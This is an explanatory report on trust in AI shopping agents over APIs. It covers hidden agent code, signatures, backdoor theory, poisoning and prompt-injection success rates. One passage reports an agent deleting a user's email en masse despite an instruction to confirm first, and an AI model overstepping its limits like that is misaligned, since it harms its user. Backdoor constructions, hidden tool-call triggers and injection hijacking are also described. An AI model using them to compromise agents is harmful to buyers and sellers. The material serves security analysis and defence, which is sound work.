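# Hidden agent code in commerce over APIs: the risk of compromised or malicious agents, and what verification can establish

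## The parties to an agent purchase and what each can see

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, given instructions, tools and a memory, chooses and carries out actions for someone. Companies now offer agents that shop, book and negotiate, and many of these agents deal with sellers through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another and receive answers without access to its inner workings. A seller that takes an order this way receives text and numbers but not the program that produced them, so the seller cannot inspect the agent to tell whether it is working as its owner intends, whether an outsider has taken it over, or whether the owner is dishonest. The buyer has the same difficulty with the seller's software, and even with the agent acting for the buyer.

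Agents still do very little of the world's buying. Bain & Company puts their share at 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of the value, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026). *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that outside agents booked four Uber rides in one week of autumn 2026. According to Under30CEO's *AI Agent Adoption Gets a Reality Check From Uber's Earnings*, they also placed about 500 Uber Eats orders that week, out of some 320 million trips and deliveries in all. There is therefore little record yet of how such purchases go wrong.

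### One purchase, message by message

Suppose an office manager needs 40 chairs and can spend at most $6,000. She uses a hosted agent, which runs on someone else's machines and which she reaches through an app. The wholesaler she buys from also uses an agent to sell. Tools for this already exist. Marketing Brew's *Tech companies are churning out agentic AI tools* describes Google's Business Agent, which answers shoppers' questions for retailers as a "virtual sales associate".

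The office manager is the *principal*, the person on whose behalf the agent acts (strictly, the principal is her employer, since it is the employer's money). The *operator* is the company that configures and runs the agent, here the firm behind the app. The *host* is whoever controls the machine the agent runs on, here a cloud company that rents computers to the operator. The *counterparty* is the party on the other side of the transaction, here the wholesaler. A *verifier* is anyone who checks a claim about an agent before relying on it. The wholesaler is a verifier when it checks the buyer's agent before shipping, and the office manager is one when she tries to find out what software she has entrusted with $6,000. The wholesaler's agent has its own principal, operator and host, and a single firm can fill several of these roles.

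The office manager types a request for 40 stackable chairs by the end of the month, for no more than $6,000 including delivery. The operator's program adds a good deal of other text to her request before sending it to the model. *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026) explains that this text usually includes instructions, profile data, memory and relevant third-party information, and that the model returns some mixture of reasoning, tool calls and an answer for the user. The office manager may see only her own request and the answer, and the wholesaler has seen nothing yet.

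Next the agent queries several wholesalers. Each one receives the query (chairs, quantity 40, a delivery postcode), a network address and perhaps an account name. Unless the agent tells them, the wholesalers don't learn the budget or which competitors it also asked. The office manager gets a shortlist that doesn't show what the agent left out. *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026) describes such an omission in a Reuters test that gave Muse, Meta's personal agent, $200 to spend on gifts. Muse set a $60 limit for athletic shoes and proposed only Skechers. It suggested Nike and Adidas after a prompt to raise the limit, although both brands sell plenty of shoes for less than $60. Most people know enough about trainers to notice that gap, but an office manager probably knows less about stackable chairs.

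The two agents then negotiate. The wholesaler's agent quotes $152 a chair, or $6,080 before delivery. The buyer's agent replies that this is too much, and after two more exchanges they settle on $145 a chair plus $120 for delivery, $5,920 in total. Each agent can see only the messages the other sends. The lowest price the wholesaler would accept is in its agent's instructions, and the $6,000 limit is in the instructions of the buyer's agent. If the buyer's agent had revealed the limit in its first message, the wholesaler would have known how high it could go, and the office manager would still see a total under $6,000. She cannot tell whether her agent bargained hard or gave away the limit unless the operator shows her the whole exchange.

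Payment brings in another party, the wallet or card company. *Stripe launches Link wallet for AI agent payments*, from The Paypers, describes how this works with Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe. The agent submits a spend request with some context, and it gets a single-use card number only after the user approves. The office manager therefore sees an amount and a description before any money moves, which is a real safeguard, though the description comes from the agent. The wallet company sees the spend request and the payment but not the negotiation that led to them. The wholesaler sees a working card number and, later, the money, but not the office manager's real card or her approval.

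When the chairs arrive, the office manager can count them and sit on them. This is the first time anyone compares the messages with the goods. The wholesaler sees a delivery confirmation and perhaps a complaint. If the chairs are flimsier than the office manager expected, she cannot tell from the chairs whether the wholesaler's listing was false, the wholesaler's agent described them wrongly, or her own agent misread an accurate description.

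### What crosses the API

An agent like hers has six parts. The wholesaler receives none of them.

| Part of the agent | In the chair purchase | Does it cross the API? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network that reads text and produces the next message or tool call | No. The wholesaler reads only the output |
| Instructions | The operator's standing rules, plus the request for 40 chairs at $6,000 or less | No, though a message may repeat a piece of them |
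| Tools | Functions for searching catalogues, sending offers and requesting payment | No. The wholesaler receives the requests they send |
| Memory | Notes on earlier purchases, the office address, her preferences | No. Single facts, such as the address, turn up in the order |
| Surrounding program | Ordinary code that feeds text to the model, runs the tools and applies any fixed limits | No |
| Host machine | The cloud company's computer | No. The wholesaler sees a network address |

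Only messages cross, and operators have commercial and security reasons to keep it that way.

The $6,000 limit can be an instruction, which the model will normally follow, or ordinary code in the surrounding program that refuses any payment above $6,000 whatever the model produces. An outsider can't tell which it is until something goes wrong. Stewart Gloster and colleagues describe how Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, let an agent manage her email and told it to "confirm before acting". Her inbox was so large that the agent lost track of the instruction and began deleting messages en masse. A check in the surrounding program that held back every deletion until she clicked a button would not have depended on the model following the instruction.

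The operator may not be able to see all of the agent either, because many operators rent a model from an AI company through another API instead of running their own. The firm behind the office manager's app then knows its own instructions, tools and code, but it sees only the model's answers, just as the wholesaler sees only the agent's.

### Three blind spots

The office manager deals with her agent through a chat window. The operator could switch to a cheaper model, or add a rule favouring wholesalers that pay it a commission, without changing anything she sees there. Stewart Gloster and colleagues argue that choices that used to be visible and reversible become harder to audit once they are delegated. But unlike everyone else in the transaction, she knows what she asked for and has a contract with the operator.

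The wholesaler has neither when it deals with her agent. In an ordinary online shop, the seller sees a logged-in account, a familiar device, a payment credential and a person clicking through the pages. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, these match closely enough for the seller to treat them as one commercial actor. Once an agent does the clicking, the seller faces three separate questions: which device or software acted, what permissions it had, and whether the human meant to make this purchase. A strong login answers the first but doesn't establish what the human intended. According to the same analysis, new shared formats for agent shopping, such as Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, rely on older login and permission standards to address this gap.

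Sellers get less data about a buyer when an agent places the order, and some of that loss can be measured. Riskified, a fraud-prevention company, tested OpenAI's Instant Checkout in ChatGPT and found that the orders lacked 34% of the data that fraud-detection models typically use, according to The Paypers' *Riskified report key takeaways*. Riskified also judged that some orders went through that a competent system should have declined. Riskified has an interest in the finding and tested only one checkout product, so the exact percentage should not carry much weight. But it is hard to dispute that some data is lost, because an agent does not move a mouse or hesitate over a form the way a customer does. In Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*, Stephanie Cohen of the internet company Cloudflare says sellers want to know who is visiting, whether the visitor is who it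 says it is, and "what their intent is". Intent is the hardest of these to determine from a message. Several retailers have responded by restricting agents. Gap and Coach let agents browse their catalogues but not complete a purchase, and Amazon has blocked Muse altogether, as NDTV Profit's *Black Friday’s AI Paradox?* reports.

Of all the parties, the two agents can see the least of each other. When the wholesaler's agent writes that a chair holds 130 kilograms and that 60 are in stock, the figures may come from the stock database or be a model's plausible guess, and the sentence reads the same either way. An honest seller can reduce the guessing. Salesforce, for example, works to supply current product data through the Universal Commerce Protocol so that agents do not suggest sold-out items, according to Marketing Brew. The buyer's agent still cannot check whether the answer it receives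 drew on that data.

The buyer's agent also has to read what the seller's agent sends to do business with it, and whatever it reads becomes part of its model's input. The seller's text can therefore change how the buyer's agent behaves, which makes this blind spot more dangerous than a simple lack of information. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for payments by agents, allows a language model to run the merchant's side as well as the buyer's, and warns that when a language model runs either side, "the Agent itself is a potential attacker".

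Even the companies at the two ends of a purchase can disagree about what happened. In *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?*, Reuters describes how Muse tried three times to buy a $25.99 skincare set from the cosmetics chain Ulta, failed, and bought from Sephora instead. Ulta said its automated protections had blocked some of Muse's requests. Meta denied that Ulta was blocking Muse. The user, who had asked for a gift, could not tell which account was right.

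### Hashes and signatures

Most methods for narrowing these blind spots rely on two tools. The first is the hash, a short string of fixed length that anyone can compute from a file of any length, such as an order or the agent's entire code, using a public procedure. The same file always gives the same string, while changing 40 chairs to 41 in an order gives a completely different one. If the procedure is sound, nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Two parties can therefore confirm that they hold the same order by comparing a few dozen characters. An operator can also publish the hash of its agent's code today and let an auditor confirm next year that the code on file is the same. A matching hash shows that two files are the same, but it is no evidence that the code is any good.

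The second tool is the digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If the wholesaler signs its final offer, the office manager's agent can confirm that the holder of the wholesaler's key signed exactly this text, and changing a single digit makes the check fail. AP2 combines the two tools. The merchant signs the checkout, and the user's mandate (a signed statement of what she has authorised the agent to buy or pay) includes the checkout's hash, which ties her approval to those 40 chairs at that price. A valid signature shows that somebody used the key, but a thief with a copy of the key can also produce valid signatures, and an honest key-holder can unknowingly sign a false statement.

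### Five questions for a verifier

The question "Can I trust this agent?" is too broad for any of these tools to answer. It breaks down into five narrower questions, and answering one does not answer the next.

1. *Who vouches for the agent?* A signature can show the wholesaler that a known operator stands behind the request. The operator may be entirely respectable and the office manager may still never have asked for chairs.
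2. *What did the user authorise?* A signed statement covering 40 chairs and $6,000 deals with that. The agent presenting the statement may nonetheless be running code that somebody has tampered with.
3. *Which program is running?* Here the verifier needs the hash of the loaded code, from a source other than the agent's own word. Even with the right program in place, the verifier does not know what that program did with this particular offer.
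4. *What did it compute?* A proof or a trustworthy record can show that a given model, fed a given input, produced a given output. That covers one output, and the input may have contained a lie.
5. *How will it behave?* This is what the office manager and the wholesaler most want to know, and it concerns purchases that have not happened yet. The evidence comes mainly from testing, and it takes the form of success rates.

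Those rates are not high at present. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that Visa had 22 agents each make 15 shopping trips for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance, and only 57% of the trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper preferred or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with a games console. According to NDTV Profit, in more than half of the failures the agent bought something that did not meet the stated requirements. Agents can make mistakes like these without an attacker's involvement, so if 40 bar stools turn up at the office, neither the manager nor the wholesaler can conclude from the stools alone that anyone has tampered with the agent.

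## Why an agent's code is hidden, and what reading it would not settle

The wholesaler in the chair purchase never sees the code of the buyer's agent because the purchase does not require it. The program stays on the operator's server and sends out only its answers. Customers of an ordinary online shop likewise see a price but not the software that set it. An operator that wanted the wholesaler to read the code would have to publish it separately, and most operators have decent reasons not to.

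### Why operators keep the code closed

Schifter (2026), in *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, describes some of these reasons from experience. Her company, Eon, runs an assistant called Buzz that passes questions about a customer's data to specialist agents. About twenty of them run inside one service, but three had to run outside it. One is a triage agent that holds credentials for live systems, which the rest of Buzz should not have. Another interprets the customer's data and has to change whenever the data model changes, on a different schedule from the assistant. The third is any agent that a customer's own team has built, which Eon can send questions to but whose source code it will never see.

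Trading agents also hold commercial secrets. If the wholesaler published its agent's instructions, buyers could read its lowest price and would offer no more than that. An operator that rents its model from an AI company has little to sell except its instructions and tools, which a rival could quickly copy if they were published. The agent's memory holds customers' addresses and past orders. The operator could remove all this and publish the rest, but the wholesaler would learn much less from it, and it would be out of date after the next release.

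Operators also worry that attackers would search published instructions for weak points. Cryptographers have long distrusted this kind of argument, because Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. But an agent's written rules only work if a model follows them, and models sometimes don't. An attacker who can read the rule "offer a refund if the customer mentions a safety defect" also knows exactly what to mention. Secrecy probably gives some protection, but not much, since an attacker can also learn the rules by sending the agent many messages.

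Closed code makes an agent's answers harder to assess, even between honest parties. Schifter's example is the answer "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week", which doesn't show which tables the agent consulted, how fresh they were or what counts as success. Buzz's main agent then repeated the number as fact. Eon therefore wrote an extension that sends the query, the sources and their age along with the answer. A wholesaler's agent could do the same for "60 chairs in stock", attaching the stock query and the time it ran without revealing its lowest price. That would help a buyer if the seller is honest, but a dishonest seller can make up the attachment along with the figure.

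### A2A's case for opacity and OWASP's case for openness

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol is a common format that agents from different companies use to hand tasks to one another, and it is designed for agents whose code is closed. Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June, and version 1.0 became final on March 12, 2026, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026). Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a short file with its name, skills, address and login requirements. A caller receives the card, a task number and progress reports, but can't see the agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

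The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)* lists "Opaque Execution" among its guiding principles. Under this principle, each agent relies on the other's stated capabilities and the messages they exchange, and neither has to reveal its reasoning, its plans or how its tools work. Version 0.2.1 of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* words the principle the same way. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* gives the usual justification, that opacity protects private data and intellectual property. Opacity also lets two companies connect their agents without agreeing on how to build them. An agent's card gives the caller some information, but the operator writes it. A signature protects the card from tampering, but as Ghumare points out, the caller must still decide whether to trust the organisation that signed it.

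OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, starts from the opposite premise. Its draft *Agent Observability Standard* calls an agent that meets the standard "an open book". OWASP's *Trustworthy Agents* argues that companies cannot trust a black box, so an agent must be instrumentable, traceable and inspectable. *Instrumentable* means that a company can hook into the agent while it runs and block an action. *Traceable* means that an investigator can follow any action back to the reasoning and the task behind it. *Inspectable* means that the agent's models, tools, software versions and builder are visible. To make them visible, OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM* proposes an Agent Bill of Materials, an inventory that changes as the agent's components change. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* makes the same demands and defines the hooks through which a company can enforce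 its rules.

A2A and OWASP conflict less than their slogans suggest because they address different relationships. OWASP writes for "the enterprise that welcomes them in", such as the office manager's employer, which has a contract with the operator and can insist on logs and an off switch. A2A covers traffic between companies that may never have dealt with each other. The same agent can be open to the employer but closed to the wholesaler, which is probably sensible for a negotiation. But the wholesaler has just as much reason to distrust a black box and fewer ways to act on that distrust, and OWASP proposes nothing for a trading partner in that position.

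The wholesaler's problem would remain even if the operator published everything, including the code, the instructions and the model.

### The published copy and the running copy

An operator can publish one program and run another. The wholesaler can download the published code and confirm that its hash matches the one on the operator's website, but both the code and the hash came from the operator. The program that answers the wholesaler's messages runs on a machine the wholesaler cannot inspect. The operator could run the published version for most sellers and a different one for this wholesaler, and people who read the published code would find nothing wrong with it.

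The running code can differ from the public copy without any bad faith. If an engineer puts an urgent fix live on Friday and updates the public copy on Monday, the two differ all weekend. An operator that rents its model has the same problem, because the AI company could change the model behind the API.

Asking the agent for its own hash does not help, because a dishonest program can send whatever hash the wholesaler expects. The evidence has to come from something the operator does not control, such as the processor, as it does in remote attestation.

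### Source code and the built program

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into instructions that a processor can run. Anyone who judges a program by its source code is therefore relying on the compiler as well. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how an attacker can exploit that. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave the argument as his lecture on receiving the Turing Award. The attack goes as follows:

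1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever the compiler translates Unix's login program, it adds a password known to the attacker that opens any account. The login program's source code stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source code will notice the change.
2. The attacker adds a further change. Whenever the compiler translates the source code of the compiler itself, it inserts both changes into the result. This uses the same trick as a program that prints out its own text.
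3. The attacker builds this altered compiler once, installs it as the official one and deletes both changes from the source code.

The source code of both the login program and the compiler is now clean. But the installed compiler still adds the password to the login program, and so does any new compiler it builds from the clean source code. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and that the same attack works through any program that handles other programs. For an agent, these programs include the software that assembles its components and loads them onto the server.

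One countermeasure is what the computer scientist David A. Wheeler called diverse double-compiling. A checker translates the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and the process has no random element, the final output should match it bit for bit. A compiler with Thompson's changes would not match, unless the unrelated compiler had the same changes. Thompson's conclusion is therefore too pessimistic for someone who has the built program and a second compiler. The wholesaler, however, has neither the agent's built program nor the compiler that produced it.

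### Rice's theorem

Suppose the office manager obtained the exact program that runs the wholesaler's selling agent. She would like a tool that reads any such program and determines whether it will ever charge more than the agreed price. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no tool can do this correctly for every program. His theorem covers any question about what a program does, rather than how its code is written, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

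The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually halts or runs forever. Suppose such a program, H, existed. One could then write a program D that applies H to D's own text and does the opposite, looping forever if H predicts that D halts and halting if H predicts that D loops. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

To get from halting to overcharging, take any program P and build a selling agent around it. When an order arrives, the agent first runs P until P halts. It then bills one dollar more per chair than the agreed price. If P runs forever, the agent never reaches the billing step and never overcharges anyone. In short:

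*the agent overcharges if and only if P halts.*

Applying a perfect overcharging detector to this agent would therefore reveal whether P halts. P could be any program, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

An agent that freezes on every order would soon lose its customers. To avoid freezing, it can run P one step further with each order, bill honestly until P halts, and then start adding the dollar. Such an agent could pass a million test purchases and overcharge on the next one.

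The theorem rules out only a tool that gives a correct yes or no for every possible program. It allows a tool that sometimes answers "don't know", and a cautious buyer could refuse to deal with any agent that gets that answer. It also allows proofs about particular programs. If every payment has to pass through a dozen lines of ordinary code that reject any amount above $6,000, a programmer can prove that no single payment above $6,000 will go through, whatever the model produces. Questions with a time limit are also easy to answer in principle, because running the agent on a given order for a million steps shows whether it overcharges within those steps.

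In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula presented *proof-carrying code*, a way of using proofs of this kind to accept programs from strangers. The recipient first publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may not touch memory outside its own area. The supplier sends the built program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient's software works out from the program the logical statement that needs proving, and a small checker confirms that the proof establishes it. Checking the proof is quick and mechanical, even though finding it may be hard. The recipient does not have to trust the supplier or even the supplier's compiler, because the proof is about the built program and not its source code. Thompson's attack would fail if the policy ruled out what the altered login program does.

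Proof-carrying code suits a recipient that runs the program itself. The wholesaler deals with a program on somebody else's server, so it would also need evidence that the server is running the program the proof covers. The policy also has to be precise enough for a formal proof, like "never pay more than $6,000" rather than "get the office a good deal on chairs."

### Model weights and run-time text

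The methods above work on the program around an agent's model, which is ordinary code, but they are much less useful for the model itself. A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training. A patient reader can find the line of ordinary code that adds a dollar to the bill, but a model's tendency to overcharge would come from very many weights that also affect its other behaviour. OWASP describes language models as opaque "from the get go", before anyone adds planning or memory to them.

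An agent's behaviour also depends on text it reads while running, such as the seller's product pages, which the seller can change after the operator has published everything. In the worst case, a page contains a prompt injection, which is text that the agent reads as data but that changes what it does. Anyone predicting the purchase from the published files would also need that day's web pages.

### Undetectable backdoors

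A dishonest trainer can also put behaviour into the weights on purpose. A model with a *backdoor* behaves normally until an input contains a planted trigger, then does what the attacker chose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change a few insignificant digits in any application so that the model approves the loan.

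One of their constructions uses digital signatures and works for any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). The firm adds a check alongside the model that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. When the firm signs an application with its key, the check overrides the model's answer. An ordinary applicant has practically no chance of submitting a valid signature by accident, and the bank cannot detect the check by sending test applications. This assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and on which most of cryptography depends. If the bank inspected the weights, it might well notice the check but still could not produce an application that triggers it.

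Goldwasser and colleagues also found backdoors that stay undetectable when the bank has all the weights and the training data. These proofs cover much simpler networks, with a single hidden layer whose weights the trainer draws at random. The firm runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, but it draws numbers that only look random and contain a secret pattern, which serves as the key. Detecting the pattern would mean solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are too hard for any computer or, for another type of network, finding groups planted in random graphs, which computer scientists also believe is hard. As with Thompson's compiler, someone who checks the published materials finds nothing wrong.

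These proofs about visible weights do not extend to the models inside today's agents. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives two reasons: the proofs need weights from a known random distribution, which pre-trained models lack, and they do not deal with the complications of passing a signal through many layers. Other researchers have since extended undetectable backdoors to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes a program unreadable without changing what it does. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, consider that approach far from practical, partly because even models without a backdoor would need to contain obfuscated circuits.

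Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for a class of deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a range. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, the statistical distance between honest and backdoored models is roughly √(*m*/*n*), up to logarithmic factors, so with strong compression no test can reliably tell them apart, however much computing power the tester has. The trainer's key turns any input into a different one that the model treats as nearly identical, and under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody else can find such pairs efficiently. In the lattice-based construction of 2022, an outsider could do better than the key-holder. Language models do not normally start with a frozen random layer, so this theorem does not cover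 them either.

Attackers more often plant a trigger by poisoning, which means slipping examples into the training data that pair the trigger with the behaviour they want. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a trigger planted only through the labels of training examples cannot have the protection of a cryptographic key. If the attacker's training can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn to recognise it too. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger was a high value in one secret position, the attacked models recognised it with 86–94% accuracy and the defender's models with 85–93%. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both were about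 50% accurate, no better than guessing, so the attack also failed. The defender needs examples of the trigger, which may be hard to get. The proof also does not cover attackers who write a trigger directly into the weights or rig the random numbers.

A user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for some 15% of inputs. To compute 40 + 2, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for 40 + *u* and 2 − *u*, and has it add the two results. The user repeats this many times with different random numbers and takes the most common answer. An attacker who corrupted the answer to 40 + 2 gains nothing, because the program never receives that question. The method needs no access to the code or weights, so it could work on a model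 behind an API. But the paper's proofs require the right answers to follow, at least approximately, a fairly simple mathematical function, and nobody has such a function for deciding which chairs an office should buy.

Practical methods for detecting backdoors have improved, but they only help people who have the model. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner identified 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, without knowing the trigger in advance, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. A buyer who relied on the scanner would still have accepted the other five compromised models.

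A backdoor in an agent can act through tool calls as well as through the reply. *SilentCall* (2026) covers agents with downloadable weights in which an ordinary cue in the background text triggers a hidden tool call, while the user gets the same reply as without the cue. An office manager who read only the chat would see nothing unusual, and cleaning the input does not help unless the defender knows the trigger. *SilentCall*'s defences therefore inspect the tool calls. The operator can do this because the calls pass through the program it runs around the model, but the wholesaler can inspect only the calls that reach its own API.

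## How a sound agent is compromised behind an unchanged interface

An outsider can turn the office manager's agent against her even if the agent has no backdoor, its operator is honest, and the code it runs matches the published copy. An agent is *compromised* when an outsider has changed its behaviour without the consent of its principal or operator. The outsider can do this through the text the agent reads, its stored memory, its tools and software packages, its credentials, the data that trained its model, or the machine it runs on. The wholesaler sees much the same thing in every case, because orders keep arriving in the usual format from the usual account.

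| Route | What the attacker must control | What changes | How long it lasts | What the wholesaler might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text the agent reads | A page, file or message that the agent will read | Only the model's input | Usually one session | An odd order, if anything |
| Stored memory | Text that the agent saves, or the store itself | Notes that the program feeds to the model later | Until somebody deletes the note | Nothing at first, then a lean in later purchases |
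| Tools and packages | A tool server or package that the operator uses | The tools or the surrounding program | Until the operator removes the bad version | Usually nothing |
| Credentials | A copy of a key or login token | Nothing in the agent | Until the token expires or somebody cancels it | Perhaps an unfamiliar network address |
| Training data | Documents that the model's developer collects | The weights | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | Nothing until a trigger appears |
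| Host machine | Administrator access | Anything | Until the operator rebuilds the machine | Only what the intruder lets through |

Someone who steals an agent's credentials can place orders in its name without altering the agent. For the wholesaler, the effect is much the same as if the agent itself had been compromised.

### Prompt injection

NIST, the US standards agency, also uses the term "agent hijacking" for a prompt injection that reaches an agent through an email, a website or a code repository. The attacker needs no account with the operator and no access to its machines. An attacker could reach the office manager's agent through a product page or a message from a seller's agent.

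The attack works because a language model receives everything as one stream of text. The operator's rules, the request for 40 chairs and the wholesaler's product page arrive one after another, with labels showing where each came from. Training teaches the model to obey the operator's part and treat the page as information, but this is learned behavior, and models sometimes deviate from it. A well-written database program avoids this problem by sending its commands and the customer's data separately, so nothing a customer types into a form can become a command.

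A verifier can detect an intruder who edits the agent's code, because its hash changes, or who swaps the model, because it no longer matches the approved one. But a prompt injection leaves the code, keys and model as the operator approved them. The agent signs the bad order with its own key, so the signature is valid.

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, measured this difference. They simulated organisations whose agents send one another requests about student records, and tried 14 kinds of attack with and without a set of checks. The checks covered signatures and certificates, whether the agent's model, tools and instructions matched approved copies, and what each tool call was allowed to do. The agents resisted 51% of prompt injections without the checks and 52% with all of them on, a difference within the experiment's noise. Against a swapped model, the same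 checks raised the defence's success rate from 0% to 100%, and against altered instructions from 27% to 100%.

The five models in that experiment were small and old (GPT-4o-mini was one of them), so 51% is no guide to current agents. Even among those five, two never resisted the injection and another resisted it 93% of the time. The comparison between attacks is more reliable, because a check that compares hashes can't catch an attack that changes no hash, however good the model is. Nguyen and Husain don't claim that it can, and they treat injection as a separate problem.

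The user may not notice either. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that make the agent do something harmful and leave no trace of it in the final answer. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that the study drew on a public contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and that attacks succeeded against every model. Some attacks need no action by the user. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak data this way.

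An agent that resists an injection can also be hard to interpret. When the security vendor Reco tested two Claude models, Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time and Opus 4.8 did so 1% of the time, because Opus 4.8 usually explained why it was refusing. A wholesaler could mistake an empty response for a broken connection.

### How often injections succeed

Attacks now succeed far less often against the best models, but not against all models. Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, launched a public tracker of safety tests on December 1, 2026. It pays for these tests itself but also does private testing for AI labs. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in the tracker's injection test, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%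 of the time. Anthropic's models were close behind. The figure for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and run, was 94.3%.

According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol withstood 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions. VentureBeat compared AI labs' safety documents and found that each lab tests different attacks in different settings, so these figures shouldn't be ranked with Gray Swan's.

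Running several models through one benchmark gives a fairer comparison. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives results from Gray Swan's injection benchmark as it stood in the summer, with 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Anthropic described a newer model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust on the external injection benchmark.

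The number of attempts matters a great deal. On a single attempt, the success rate against Opus 5 was only 0.2%. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* = 0.002, the chance of at least one success is 3% in 15 attempts, 18% in 100 and 86% in 1,000. An attacker who can try a thousand times for almost nothing will therefore probably get through a defence that stops 99.8% of attempts.

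The formula somewhat overstates the danger because attempts are not independent. It predicts 3% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts, and the measured figure was 2%. The gap is much wider for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model that VentureBeat covered in February. When that model worked through a graphical interface with no extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. The formula predicts near-certain success well before the 200th attempt, but the measured rate by then was 78.6%. Presumably some tasks are easy to hijack and others are very hard, which an average does not show. The same model was never hijacked in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so a rate measured in one setting may be badly wrong for another.

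A benchmark can also understate the risk, because it replays known attacks, while a real attacker can rewrite an attack after each failure. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes small models that researchers had hardened with a new training method. Off-the-shelf attacks on these models worked less than 0.5% of the time, but attackers that kept rewriting their text for around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen as known weak spots.

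The same researchers found that a model trained on more attacks can be easier to hijack. They retrained one copy of a model on 7,132 successful attacks from one automated tool and another copy on 4,282 from a second tool. At worst, new attacks hijacked the first copy on 19 of 40 tasks and the second on 11. The researchers think this happens because such tools find one trick that works and then reword it, so the larger set contained more copies but not many more tricks. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the pattern appeared in three of four setups. An operator's claim that its agent has survived thousands of attacks is therefore weaker evidence of security than it sounds.

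Safeguards outside the model also help. They cut the 78.6% figure for Opus 4.6 to 57.1%. In a browser test of Opus 5, attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time against the bare model. After Anthropic added one program to scan what the model reads and another to review risky actions, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Space Lab. That result is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%. But filters can also keep an agent from doing its job. A buyer's agent that discards every suspicious product page is safe from those pages but may never complete a purchase. Help Net Security describes a detector called PromptGuard that discards any document it flags as suspicious, including the information the agent needs from it. Under one attack, the agent behind it completed only 16% of its users' tasks.

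For a seller, the number of agents that read a page may matter more than the number of attempts on any one agent. If 10,000 buyers' agents each read the same poisoned listing once, and each has a 0.2% chance of being hijacked, the attacker can expect about 20 hijacked purchases on average. Many of those agents use the same model, so the actual number is more likely to be either zero or very large.

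### Memory, tools and packages

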